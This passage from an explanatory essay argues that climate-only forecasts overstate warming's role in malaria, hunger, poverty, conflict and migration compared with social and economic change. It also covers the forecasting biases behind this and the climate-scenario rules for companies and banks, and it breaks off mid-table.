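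Gething's comparison left open the possibility that warming had added malaria cases while better control removed many more. Carlson, Carleton and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of climate change separately in *The past and future impact of climate change on childhood malaria*. They used 50,425 surveys of African children from 1900 to 2016 to estimate how the share infected responds to temperature and to very wet or dry months, comparing each province with itself over time. They then applied these estimates to simulations from ten climate models, each run once with human emissions and once without.

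By 2010–2014, human-caused warming had raised the share of children infected by an estimated 0.07 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is from a fall of 0.41 points to a rise of 0.60, and only 59 percent of the simulations showed any increase. Over roughly the same period, the share infected fell by 16 points, from 40 percent to 24 percent, which is more than 200 times the estimated effect of warming. The eradication campaign of 1955 to 1969 alone lowered the share by almost 5 points on average while it ran.

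The regional effects are larger than the small average. Carlson and colleagues estimate that warming raised the share by 0.6 points in southern Africa and 0.8 points in the East African highlands, and lowered it by 0.4 points in West Africa, where many places were already hotter than the mosquitoes prefer. They expect the decline in West Africa to reach 4.5 points by 2100 if emissions are very high. In southern Africa and the East African highlands, holding warming below 2°C instead of letting it reach 3°C would prevent about 5 cases per 1,000 children by 2100, although the uncertainty range includes no benefit.

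The team's projections change only the climate, although labels such as "SSP5–RCP8.5" could easily lead a reader to think that society changes too. The team says it chose not to make assumptions about future nets, drugs or incomes, and therefore did not project how much malaria there will be in total.

Even the direction of the climate effect depends on what researchers model. *Climate Change Favors African Malaria Vector Mosquitoes* (2025) projects that conditions will improve for three important mosquito species, putting 200 million more people at risk. Smith et al. (2024) modelled rivers and other surface water, where mosquitoes breed, and expect the area suitable for malaria to shrink from 2025 onward.

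### Nets, spraying and funding

Sadoine, Zinszer and colleagues (2024) varied mosquito control as well as climate in *Predicting malaria risk considering vector control interventions under climate change scenarios*. They modelled weekly malaria cases at six Ugandan clinics between 2010 and 2018 using temperature, humidity, rain, vegetation, and whether the area had received insecticide-treated bed nets or indoor spraying. They then ran 14 regional climate projections through the model.

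Without any control, the median number of cases a year rises from about 16,800 in the climate of 1975–2004 to 21,300 in the climate of 2036–2065, on a middling emissions path. Nets cut cases by 35 percent, spraying by 64 percent and the two together by 76 percent. Applying those reductions to the medians gives this table:

| Cases a year | Climate of 1975–2004 | Climate of 2036–2065 |
|---|---|---|
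| No control | 16,800 | 21,300 |
| Nets | 10,900 | 13,800 |
| Spraying | 6,100 | 7,700 |
| Nets and spraying | 3,900 | 5,000 |

A warmer Uganda with nets alone has fewer cases than the cooler Uganda had without control. Warming raises cases by the same proportion in every row, but it adds about 4,500 cases without control and about 1,100 with both kinds of control. A climate-only forecaster who reads just the top row gets a rise of 27 percent.

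The estimates are rough, with the future total without control ranging from about 11,800 to 70,600 across the simulations. Sadoine and colleagues also held income and clinic visits at their 2010–2018 averages and assumed that insecticides will work as well in 2050 as they did then. Mosquitoes are evolving resistance, so that assumption may overstate how well the nets will work.

Papua New Guinea fits the Ugandan pattern. Health workers there began handing out treated nets on a large scale in 2009, and better drugs and rapid tests followed within three years. By 2022, malaria in most areas above 1,500 metres had fallen more than tenfold, according to *Climate Change Is Expected to Expand Malaria Transmission Range* (2025). A forecaster looking only at temperature would have expected it to rise there. Below 500 metres, where the parasite is well established, the rate in 2022 was about the same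 as in 2009. Control seems to work best where transmission is unstable, so warming could undo some of the highlands' progress by making transmission there more stable.

*Near-term climate change impacts on sub-national malaria transmission* (Lubinda, Haque and colleagues, 2021) reports that malaria increased in 25 of Zambia's 72 districts between 2000 and 2016 and declined in only 13, although the government applied the same control strategy nationwide. The paper links the increases to a narrowing gap between daytime and night-time temperatures. The results show that control programmes do not always reduce malaria, but they are weak evidence about warming. Both daytime highs and night-time lows fell in the districts where malaria rose, and the temperature trends explained only a few percent of the variation. Clinics also changed how they confirmed and reported cases partway through the period.

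The strongest case for giving climate more weight comes from Kenya. In *Climate, Interventions, and Malaria Outcomes in a Warming World*, Nyawanda, Ochomo and colleagues (2025) argue that in particular places the weather already affects malaria as much as the usual interventions, and sometimes more. Rain and humidity raise cases one to two months later, so nets that arrive after the rains have started do less good. Carlson and colleagues also found that month-to-month swings in local weather can affect malaria as much as a major control programme.

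These findings are compatible with the tiny effect of warming over a century. In one district, the difference between a wet season and a dry one is far larger than the change in average climate between 1901 and 2014, and good and bad seasons largely cancel out over time. Nyawanda and colleagues warn against extrapolating relationships found over a few years to decades. A health officer deciding when to deliver nets should therefore watch the weather closely, but a forecaster estimating malaria in 2050 should spend more time on whether the nets will have funding.

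Unreliable funding is a serious risk to malaria control. In Zimbabwe, malaria deaths rose from 45 to 143 between early 2024 and mid-2025, partly because foreign funding arrived late, according to *Malaria Elimination in Suriname, Timor‐Leste and Georgia* (2026). *Predictive Modelling of Climate‐Driven Malaria Transmission for Optimal Control* (2026) models Mberengwa, a Zimbabwean district close to eliminating the disease. Its results suggest that consistent spraying and other control measures could prevent epidemics in every warming scenario tested, but it identifies inconsistent use of the available tools as the main obstacle. Including social change in a forecast therefore means allowing for setbacks as well as progress.

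### When storms damage the defences

In January 2026, Tasmin Symons, Peter Gething and colleagues at the Malaria Atlas Project published a projection in *Nature* with a much larger climate effect. They estimated that climate change will cause 123 million extra malaria cases and 532,000 extra deaths in Africa between 2024 and 2050. Gething had called climate a distraction sixteen years earlier.

Tandon (2026), in *Climate change could lead to 500,000 ‘additional’ malaria deaths in Africa*, describes a study that compared a future on an intermediate emissions path with one in which temperatures stop rising. The study separated two ways climate affects malaria. The first is ecological: heat and rain affect mosquitoes and parasites. This raises cases by only 0.12 percent by 2050, which is consistent with Gething's earlier work. The second is disruption from floods and cyclones, which destroy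 houses and nets, cut roads and close clinics. Disruption accounts for 79 percent of the extra cases and 93 percent of the extra deaths.

Africa had about 246 million malaria cases and 569,000 deaths in 2023. Spread over 26 years, the extra cases come to about 4.7 million a year, or 2 percent of the 2023 figure, and the extra deaths to about 20,000 a year, or between 3 and 4 percent. Half a million extra deaths is a terrible toll, but malaria now kills about that many people in Africa in a single year, so a modest change in funding or vaccination could prevent or cause more deaths than that.

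The projection also assumes that malaria control stays as it is. The Ifakara Health Institute's *MALARIA* (2026), an account from a Tanzanian centre whose scientists took part in the study, states this assumption explicitly. The Malaria Atlas Project's *Climate change could cause more than 500,000 malaria deaths* (2026) adds that the projected effects of disruption are what to expect if nobody acts to reduce them. Sturdier houses and well-stocked village health workers would reduce the number of deaths attributed to climate change. Weaker control could also reduce that number, because storms would have less to destroy, but there would be far more malaria deaths overall.

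The two 2026 *Nature* papers reach different conclusions about floods. Carlson and colleagues found that extreme rain had made no distinguishable difference to the historical climate effect on malaria. But they measured malaria only within about four months of a very wet month, and warned that poor rainfall records might hide part of the effect. Symons and colleagues think that damage to homes and clinics can raise malaria for months or years. Most of the 532,000 projected deaths depend on how long recovery takes, which researchers have not settled.

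### Hunger

Research on hunger more often lets population and income grow, so the sizes of the effects are easier to compare. In *Ozone pollution reduction partially offsets the negative impact of climate change mitigation*, Xia, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) ran six models of world farming, trade and food prices, all using SSP2, the middle Shared Socioeconomic Pathway.

If the climate stays as it is now, the number of people at risk of hunger falls from about 720 million in 2020 to 334 million in 2050, mainly because incomes rise in poorer countries. Warming on a high-emissions path adds 7.5 million, and the accompanying ozone pollution adds 2 million. A forecaster who applied the climate of 2050 to the society of 2020 would miss a fall about fifty times as large as the effect of warming. The six models also differ much more about society than about climate. Their estimates for 2050 without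 further warming range from 131 million to 375 million, while most put the effect of warming between 5 million and 39 million.

Climate policy matters more than warming in these results. Xia and colleagues assume a worldwide carbon tax that covers farming. The tax raises costs, and energy crops and new forests compete with food for land, which puts 61 million more people at risk of hunger by 2050. Cleaner air improves crop yields and reduces that number by about 8 million. In one of the models, the number of people the policy puts at risk falls from 93 million to 67 million if the world follows SSP1, a scenario with slower population growth and higher incomes. These results don't show that cutting emissions is a mistake, because the models stop in 2050, before most of the benefit of avoided warming arrives, and governments could spend the tax revenue on protecting the poor.

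Forecasts vary much more when they include other social pathways. Michiel van Dijk and colleagues pooled 57 studies in a 2021 analysis in *Nature Food*. Across the social pathways, the projected change in the number of people at risk of hunger from 2010 to 2050 ranged from −91 percent to +8 percent. Including climate change raised the upper end to +30 percent and left the lower end unchanged. Climate change therefore adds most to hunger in the worst futures, where people have the least money to buy food when harvests fail.

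*Disability-adjusted life years due to chronic and hidden hunger* (Sulser, Beach and colleagues, 2021) measures the damage to health instead, by adding the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability. Without climate change, the world's yearly loss from hunger and poor diets is projected to grow by over 30 million such years between 2010 and 2050. Climate change makes the increase nearly 10 percent larger. The loss per person falls, but population growth, above all in Africa, more than cancels the improvement.

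Although this effect on health is small, the effect on crops is large. In Sulser and colleagues' projections for sub-Saharan Africa, the daily supply of cereals per person rises from 1,067 kilocalories in 2010 to 1,181 in 2050 without climate change, but only to 1,092 with it. Climate change thus removes more than three-quarters of the gain. The health burden barely changes because average income nearly quadruples in both cases and people eat more of other foods. Without that income growth, the lost cereals would matter much more.

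The expected income growth may well not happen. Earlier models, which assumed that incomes would grow steadily, did not predict the recent rise in hunger, and they generally leave out wars and bans on food exports. Forecasters should treat the fall to 334 million as a projection that depends on assumptions about income, just as the extra 7.5 million depends on assumptions about emissions.

### Poverty

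*Shock Waves*, a 2016 World Bank report by Stephane Hallegatte and colleagues, examines what happens when economic development and climate change together. The economists started from household surveys in 92 countries and built two versions of 2030. In one, growth is fast and widely shared and public services improve, while in the other, growth is slow and unequal. They then added climate change, which hurts poor people mainly by raising food prices, spreading disease and destroying what they own.

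| People in extreme poverty, 2030 | Good development | Bad development |
|---|---|---|
| Without climate change | 142 million | 900 million |
| Added by climate change, low impact | 3 million | 35 million |
| Added by climate change, high impact | 16 million | 122 million |

Newspapers reported that climate change could push 100 million people into poverty, a number that belongs to the right-hand column. The number of people in poverty differs by 758 million between good and bad development, about six times the worst climate effect. The size of the climate effect also depends on development. The same severe climate impacts push nearly eight times as many people into poverty under bad development, where more people live just above the poverty line without savings or insurance. The World Bank's 2020 revision put the climate effect at 32 million to 132 million people in most scenarios.

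Events since then have been closer to the bad scenario. In 2024, after the pandemic and years of weak growth in Africa, the Bank counted almost 700 million people in extreme poverty. It had raised the poverty line since the 2016 report, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but 142 million by 2030 is no longer a realistic forecast. The study's larger climate numbers therefore deserve more weight today.

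### War

In 2009, Marshall Burke and colleagues published a bold forecast of civil war in Africa. They compared temperatures in African countries from 1981 to 2002 with the occurrence of civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people in a year. In an average year, about 11 percent of the countries had such a war. A year that was 1°C warmer than usual raised that share by about 4.5 percentage points, and by a further 0.9 points the year after, for a combined relative increase of about half.

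"Warming Increases the Risk of Civil War in Africa" applied the historical link between temperature and civil war to the warming that climate models projected, and estimated that armed conflict in Africa would rise by 54 percent by 2030. If the new wars were as deadly as the recent ones, they would cause an additional 393,000 battle deaths. The study also allowed for rising incomes and the spread of democracy, and found that these did not offset the effect of temperature. It left out the other causes of war and assumed that a pattern observed over two decades would hold for the next three.

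Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, replied in 2010 that the climate was not to blame. The link disappeared when he used other definitions of civil war or other statistical controls. He found better explanations in the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, in poverty, and in the collapse of the Cold War system that had propped up many governments. Burke and his colleagues answered that Buhaug's controls were statistically unsound and that their own finding held with other climate data and other ways of counting major wars. They also reported that the link weakened when they added the years after 2002, during which Africa warmed but grew richer and more peaceful. This weakening should have worried forecasters, because the forecast was about the years after 2002.

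The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in organised violence, recorded more than 100,000 battle deaths in Ethiopia in 2022 alone. But a large total cannot confirm the 2009 forecast of 393,000 extra deaths from warming, because nobody can observe an Africa that did not warm. The fighters' aims are a better clue to whether warming caused these wars. The Ethiopian war grew out of a struggle between the federal government and the party from Tigray that had previously dominated it. In Sudan, two generals who had taken power together went to war in 2023 over control of the armed forces. Islamist insurgents are fighting for territory in Nigeria and Somalia. Drought and lost pasture may have made recruiting easier in some of these places, but a model of African temperatures would not have predicted the war between Sudan's generals.

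In 2019, Katharine Mach of Stanford led an attempt to settle the dispute by questioning eleven experts at length, including Burke and Buhaug. They estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. All of them ranked other causes higher, especially poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They put the chance that climate would substantially raise the risk of conflict at 13 percent in a world about 2°C warmer, and at 26 percent in one about 4°C warmer. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but Burke and Buhaug, who had disagreed over the statistical analysis, both signed a paper that treats climate as a real, secondary and growing cause of war.

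### Migration

The British environmentalist Norman Myers estimated in 1995 that the world already had 25 million environmental refugees. He thought the number could double by 2010 and that global warming might eventually displace 200 million people. He started from the populations of places exposed to rising seas, drought and other environmental damage, and assumed that large numbers of them would have to leave. Myers later admitted his figures had required "heroic extrapolations".

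Institutions repeated the figures but left out the admission. In 2005, the United Nations University warned that there could be 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, and the UN Environment Programme published an online map of the places they would leave. In 2011, a journalist compared the map with new censuses and found that the population had grown in several of the places people were supposed to be fleeing. The Environment Programme took the map down.

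Whether the forecast's number was wrong depends on what counts as a refugee. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, which tracks people who flee within their own countries, estimated that sudden disasters drove more than 40 million people from their homes in 2010, most of them in floods in Asia. Many returned within weeks or months and few crossed a border, so the permanent exodus that Myers's readers imagined did not happen.

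Later modellers have let society vary. The World Bank's 2021 *Groundswell* report projected that by 2050 between 44 million and 216 million people in six developing regions would move within their own countries because of slow changes such as failing water supplies and crops. The low figure assumes both lower emissions and more equal development. Hélène Benveniste and colleagues found in 2022 that climate change could cut international emigration among the poorest people by more than 10 percent by 2100 in a medium scenario, because it leaves them unable to afford the journey. A climate-only model counts these people as migrants, although they are stuck in worsening conditions and may need help more urgently.

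Boas, Sterly and colleagues (2025), in *Climate-induced redistribution of people is not inevitable*, conclude that models based only on climate or the environment are liable to predict too much migration. Such models leave out family networks, attachment to home, borders and conflict, which all matter in ordinary migration research. The 37 researchers, including Hulme, also describe what happens when officials mistake a projection for a forecast. Officials in the Marshall Islands have said that donors hold back from funding ambitious protection because they fear the islands will become uninhabitable anyway. In Costa Rica, the government declared whole villages uninhabitable, which cut them off from public money for adaptation. Most of the families stayed and faced the same hazards with less help.

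### The human climate niche

Boas and colleagues were responding to a 2024 article that anticipated an "inevitable global redistribution of people" from the global South to the North. That claim draws on the idea of a human climate niche, the range of temperatures in which most people have lived.

Chi Xu and colleagues introduced the calculation in 2020. They sorted the world's land by average annual temperature and counted how many people live at each temperature. People cluster most densely around 13°C, with a smaller peak around 27°C, and reconstructions suggest that the pattern has been broadly similar for thousands of years. They then replaced today's temperatures with those of a warmer world and counted the people whose homes would be in climates where few people have lived.

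Timothy Lenton, Xu and colleagues refined the method in 2023. They estimated that climate change had already put more than 600 million people, about 9 percent of humanity, outside the niche. With 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, roughly what they expected under the policies of the time, 22 to 39 percent would be outside it. They call an annual average temperature of at least 29°C unprecedented heat, and estimated that about 2 billion people would live in it at 2.7°C of warming, compared with about 400 million at 1.5°C.

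The fivefold difference is a good reason to cut emissions. Counting people also gives everyone equal weight. Christian Franzke, a climate scientist at Pusan National University, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research quantifying the impact of increased average temperature* (2023) that poor countries look less damaged in economic estimates simply because they have less money to lose.

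The count is hard to interpret. The 600 million people outside the niche already live there, so being outside it doesn't make a place uninhabitable. Franzke notes that the study's population projections put most growth in places that are already hot. Part of the increase in the count therefore comes from births. The count also leaves out incomes, buildings and electricity, which largely determine how heat affects people.

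Khartoum shows how much a climate-only forecast can leave out. Its average annual temperature is about 30°C, above the threshold for unprecedented heat. Yet the city grew from a few hundred thousand people in the 1950s to more than six million, because it offered work, schools and safety from wars elsewhere in Sudan. When millions of people fled in 2023, they were escaping the war between the two generals. One city proves little about two billion people, and a summer in Khartoum without power is dangerous. But a population forecast based only on temperature would have missed both the seventy years of growth and the reason people eventually left.

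Selby, Hulme and Cramer (2024), in *There is no human climate niche*, reject the idea altogether. They call its premises determinist and out of date, and say that it makes climate too central to humanity's problems and misses the main reasons people are vulnerable to climate. Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute thought the statistics looked robust, but told the Science Media Centre that many people live at around 13°C and 27°C because large river deltas happen to lie there, and deltas have good soil, water and trade. The peaks in the curve therefore do not show which temperatures suit people best.

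The critics are right that a map of where people have lived does not show where they can live. But calling the niche determinist goes too far, because Lenton and colleagues do not claim that temperature determines how societies turn out. The niche is useful as a count of how many people will face heat that few have coped with before. Lisa Schipper, a geographer at Bonn, suggested roughly that reading to the Science Media Centre, and warned against concluding either that everyone outside the niche will leave or that they can all adapt. Writers go wrong when they turn the count into a forecast of migration.

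### Where climate does dominate

A forecast that changes only the climate can still be mostly right, and warm-water coral reefs are the clearest case. Corals live with algae that feed them. When the water stays about 1°C above the usual summer maximum for several weeks, the corals expel the algae, turn white and often die. The IPCC estimated in 2018 that 70 to 90 percent of reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming, and more than 99 percent at 2°C. During a global bleaching event that began in 2023, more than 80 percent of the world's reef area experienced heat high enough to cause bleaching.

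Overfishing and dirty water also harm reefs, but good local management doesn't protect corals from extreme heat the way nets protect children from malaria. Terry Hughes and colleagues studied the Great Barrier Reef after the extreme heat of 2016 and found that clean water and limits on fishing had made almost no difference to how badly corals bleached. Healthier reefs may recover faster between heatwaves, but the heatwaves now come too close together for many reefs to recover. Biologists are breeding corals that tolerate more heat, and engineers have tried shading small patches of reef, but nobody can do either across an ocean.

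Long-term sea level is a similar case. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that over the next 2,000 years the sea will rise by about 2 to 3 metres if warming peaks at 1.5°C and by 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5°C. Oceans take centuries to warm through and ice sheets take longer to melt, so today's emissions commit people to a rise they will have few ways to stop later. For a given amount of warming, almost nothing else people do will much change sea level in 2300.

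People can intervene between the climate and the outcome for malaria and hunger, but not for reefs or the long-run sea level. Using nets, sprays, drugs and now vaccines changes malaria outcomes within a few years by far more than warming does. Higher incomes do the same for hunger. Nothing except limiting warming works at the scale needed to protect reefs from bleaching. For sea level, the period matters as well. A city has decades to raise its sea walls by half a metre, but no engineer has shown how to defend every coast against a ten-metre rise.

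The test can give different results for two questions about the same place. Sea level at a low coral island in 2200 depends mainly on warming and ice. The island's population in 2050 also depends on whether donors pay for raised land and fresh water, on fishing income, and on whether a neighbouring country offers visas. A forecaster can let climate lead when forecasting the sea level, but has to vary the other factors too when forecasting the population.

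## Setting the question and listing the causes of change

Warming can dominate one outcome in a place and barely affect another, so a forecaster cannot know how much attention it deserves before choosing the outcome. Many teams instead pick a climate scenario first, because climate modellers publish ready-made ones, and then ask what effects it would have. They have therefore chosen the main cause before considering the outcome.

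### Fixing the outcome, place and date

"What will warming do to this city?" specifies a cause but no outcome. Every correct answer is an effect of warming, so an analyst could work on the question for a year without needing to know that demographers expect the city to double in size. "How many people here will suffer dangerous heat in 2050?" specifies an outcome, a place and a date, so the answer has to account for anything that changes the number, including warming.

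The question about dangerous heat still needs tighter wording so that someone can check the answer in 2050. The US National Weather Service's "danger" category starts at 103°F (about 39°C) on the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, and a forecaster can count the days that reach that level. "Suffer" is harder to measure because hospitals miss most heat illness, but surveys can show how many people have no cooling at home. The question should cover the built-up area as it will be in 2050, because a forecast for the area within today's city limits would leave out everyone in the new suburbs.

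The rest of the method is easier to follow with an example, so take an invented city. It has 2.0 million people, 60 percent of them have no cooling, and it has 20 days of dangerous heat a year. Its exposure is

2,000,000 people × 0.60 × 20 days = 24 million person-days a year.

One person-day is one person without cooling going through one dangerous day. The measure is crude, because it leaves out a builder who has air conditioning at home but works in the sun, and it counts a woman of 80 the same as a man of 20. It measures exposure and doesn't directly measure illness or death. But it is simple to calculate, and any cause that affects the total must change at least one of the three numbers.

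Forecasters should choose an outcome based on a decision that somebody has to make. The city's health department, which is thinking about opening public cooling centres, needs to know about the 1.2 million people without cooling. The electricity company cares more about the 800,000 who have it, because they determine peak demand on a hot afternoon. Both forecasts involve the same climate, but the causes that matter most may differ.

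### Why a named cause crowds out the rest

Even when the question is neutral, people give too much weight to the causes they are shown. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible faults into branches, for a car that will not start. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Some students saw the whole diagram, and others saw one with three branches missing. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility, and each diagram had a branch for "all other problems".

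| Share of failures put down to | Full diagram (93 students) | Diagram with three branches removed (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starter, ignition and mischief | 39% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

Students put 14 percent of failures under "all other problems" and shared the rest among the causes they could see. If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put 47 percent there. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did a little better, giving that branch 22 percent when they should have given it 44 percent. The groups were small, with only 16 mechanics looking at the shortened diagram, but later experiments point the same way. Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and found that the main cause was that people judge by what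 comes easily to mind. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who know more about a subject are less biased, though they still do not adjust fully.

A climate-only study that ends with a paragraph on "other factors" is a fault tree of this kind, with one detailed branch and a box for everything else.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Write s(A) for the support that a description A brings to mind. The judged probability of A, as against B, is then

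P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting an alternative into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually raises its total support, because people think of parts they had overlooked or take parts more seriously once they see them listed. Suppose a forecaster finds warming and "everything else" equally convincing as the main cause of a city's future heat problem, with a support of 3 each. Warming then gets 3 out of 6, or 50 percent. If she replaces "everything else" with population, incomes and housing, and each has a support of 2, the alternatives add up to 6 and warming drops to 3 out of 9, or 33 percent, even though she has learned nothing new about the city.

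Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent. The other half had a list that named three more diagnoses, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31 percent from the first group and 16 percent from the second. The wording also affected treatment. Among medical students who read about a patient with a headache and fever, 20 percent would have ordered a brain scan when the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32 percent when the notes also listed four more serious conditions.

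Unpacking does not always work this way. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples made no difference and that naming unusual ones lowered the estimate. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", probably because the examples drew their attention away from heart disease and cancer. In a related bias, people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options a list contains. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated a 2003 set of experiments on this bias and found a weaker effect in some scenarios and no consistent effect in others.

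Listing the causes of an event can make it seem more likely, but giving each cause its own probability can make it seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from flea bites, and asked them to mark the likelihood on an unnumbered scale. People who saw only the total put it at 56 out of 100 on average. Those who also saw a list of seven kinds of flea put it at 61, and those who saw the list with each flea's own small percentage put it at 48. In later replications, much of the drop came from a minority of people who overlooked the total or averaged the percentages instead of adding them. The drop disappeared when people did a practice sum first.

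The examples on a forecaster's list should differ from one another. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, ran four experiments with 1,115 people. Some judged the chance that a businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and others saw Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. The more varied list led to higher estimates overall, which fits the idea that three Eastern European capitals make people think of Eastern Europe and little else. A team that lists heat, drought and flooding as its causes of change will probably think of storms next, and is less likely to think of a change in migration law.

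A forecaster can also know about every cause and still overrate the one under discussion. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students in California and the Midwest. Some rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5, and the rest predicted the ratings of someone like themselves at another of the universities. Californians liked their climate 2.35 points more than Midwesterners liked theirs, but the two groups' satisfaction with life as a whole differed by only 0.01. Students in both regions predicted a gap of about 0.6 in California's favour. They also rated climate as more important when imagining someone in the other region than when imagining someone in their own.

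Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion, and wrote that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think". They began the research to find out how well people can judge the effect of a changed climate on future generations, and suspected that people would exaggerate it. Their experiment does not establish that, because sunshine on a Californian campus is very different from a deadly heatwave in a city without power, and satisfaction is a poor measure of who dies. But the result is a reason to check the importance of a cause by calculation, since a cause feels more important the longer people think about it.

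### Rules that call only for climate scenarios

Large organisations have another reason to concentrate on climate. Regulators and investors want climate scenarios from them and seldom want any others that look as far ahead.

The main global rule is IFRS S2, a company reporting standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in June 2023. The board cannot compel anyone to use it, but regulators in more than thirty jurisdictions have adopted it or are moving to. A company that applies the standard must use climate scenarios to assess how well its strategy would hold up. It must name the scenarios and say whether they cover a diverse range and whether one of them fits the latest international climate agreement, currently the Paris Agreement. The method has to suit the company's circumstances, so small companies may use a written narrative, while large ones need proper modelling.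 The board's December 2025 amendments concerned the reporting of greenhouse gas emissions and did not change these requirements. Some countries go further, such as Australia, where the law requires at least two scenarios, one with warming of 1.5°C and one with warming well above 2°C.

IFRS S2 requires companies to disclose the main assumptions in their scenarios, including those about economic trends, technology, energy use and regional conditions such as demographics and land use. But companies do not have to vary these assumptions separately. A company can meet the requirement with a 1.5°C future and a 3°C future that have the same population, trade rules and non-energy technology.

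Central banks have encouraged the same pattern. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of more than 140 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks and insurers use to test their balance sheets. The NGFS does not require anyone to use them, but supervisors have built compulsory exercises on them, as the European Central Bank did in its 2022 climate stress test. The fifth edition, published in November 2024, has seven long-term scenarios, which differ in how far, how soon and how evenly governments cut emissions. All seven take their background population and economic growth from SSP2, the middle of the five SSPs. In the Fragmented World scenario, countries' climate policies diverge, but a bank could not use it to study a war over Taiwan. In May 2025 the NGFS added four short-term scenarios, running to 2030, which combine climate policy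 or disasters with shocks to the economy and financial markets.

Banks that rely on a shared set of scenarios also share its errors. The fifth edition took its estimate of economic damage from the *Nature* paper on lost income, which was later retracted. Any bank that had used that estimate therefore had unreliable damage figures, whatever it had assumed about the climate.

There is a good reason for these rules: companies used to say almost nothing useful about climate risk, and investors could not price it. Annual reports already cover war, recession and competition, and banks already run stress tests for financial crises, but those tests usually look two or three years ahead. When a board wants to discuss 2050, the only numbers it has are often the climate ones, which puts the directors in the same position as the students who saw the shortened diagram.

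An organisation can correct this cheaply and still comply. It can run each climate scenario against two or more of the SSPs, and add a scenario in which warming follows its expected course but something else goes badly wrong, such as the collapse of a main export market. IFRS S2 also requires a company to disclose whether and how it prioritises climate risks relative to other risks. Most readers would learn more from a full ranking in that disclosure than from a sentence confirming that one exists.

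Governments often make such a ranking already. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes national risk assessments in which specialists in ecological, economic, social and other risks meet about every five years, choose the most significant risks and estimate the probability and impact of each. They therefore judge climate by the same measures as terrorism and nuclear accidents. But these assessments mostly concern separate events, and are less suited to slow changes such as ageing or the spread of air conditioning.

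### Where Shell and American intelligence analysts put climate

Organisations that plan for their own purposes tend to consider a wider range of causes of change. The oil and gas company Shell has published scenarios for decades, and *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* is about energy and artificial intelligence (AI). In the Surge scenario, AI raises productivity, economies grow faster and the world uses more energy. In Archipelagos, governments put national security and borders first, trade suffers and new technology spreads more slowly. Warming is a result in both scenarios, since it depends on how much fuel people burn. For Horizon, Shell's planners assumed that the world would reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and asked what would have to happen on the way.

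*Global Trends 2040* (2021), from the US National Intelligence Council, which advised American leaders on long-term threats, covers a broader subject. It starts with four structural forces (demography, the environment, economics and technology), considers how societies and states might respond, and presents five scenarios. Four are mainly about relations between states, especially whether the United States and China compete, trade or retreat into separate blocs. In the fifth, Tragedy and Mobilization, climate change sets off the events, and a global food crisis in the early 2030s leads the European Union and China to head a worldwide effort to repair the environment.

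| | What separates the scenarios | Place of climate | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGFS, fifth edition (2024) | Timing and strength of climate policy | The subject of every scenario | Not a separate driver |
| Shell (2025) | AI-led growth, national rivalry, a net-zero goal | A result in two scenarios and a goal in one | Drives growth in Surge |
| *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | Relations between states and how they handle shared problems | One of four background forces, and the trigger in one scenario | One of several new technologies |

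None of these arrangements is right for every purpose. Shell wants to know how much energy people will buy and, because it sells oil and gas, has an interest in futures where they buy plenty. Its scenarios therefore explain how AI and rivalry could affect emissions much better than how warming could affect people. The intelligence analysts were concerned with American security, so they wrote a lot about rivalry between states. A health department that adopted either set unchanged would be answering Shell's question or the analysts' question instead of its own.

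The intelligence analysts published in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and treated AI as important but as one technology among several. Four years later, Shell's planners made it the main driver of a whole scenario. Climate's place on a list of drivers is fairly stable, because the physics changes slowly and researchers have studied it for decades. Other drivers can go from a brief mention to a main cause within a few years, so a forecaster has to make a new list each time.

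### From a checklist to a ranking

Planners commonly use a checklist of five headings: social, technological, economic, environmental and political (STEEP). The headings make a team look beyond its own speciality. It helps to write beside each possible change which number in the forecast it would alter. A first pass for the invented city might look like this.

| Heading | What could change by 2050 | What it alters |
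|---|---|---|
| Social | Villagers move in, or refugees arrive from a war nearby | Population |
| Social | The population ages | None of the three numbers |
| Technological | Air conditioners become cheaper and use less power | Share without cooling |
| Economic | Incomes rise or stall, and electricity prices change | Share without cooling |
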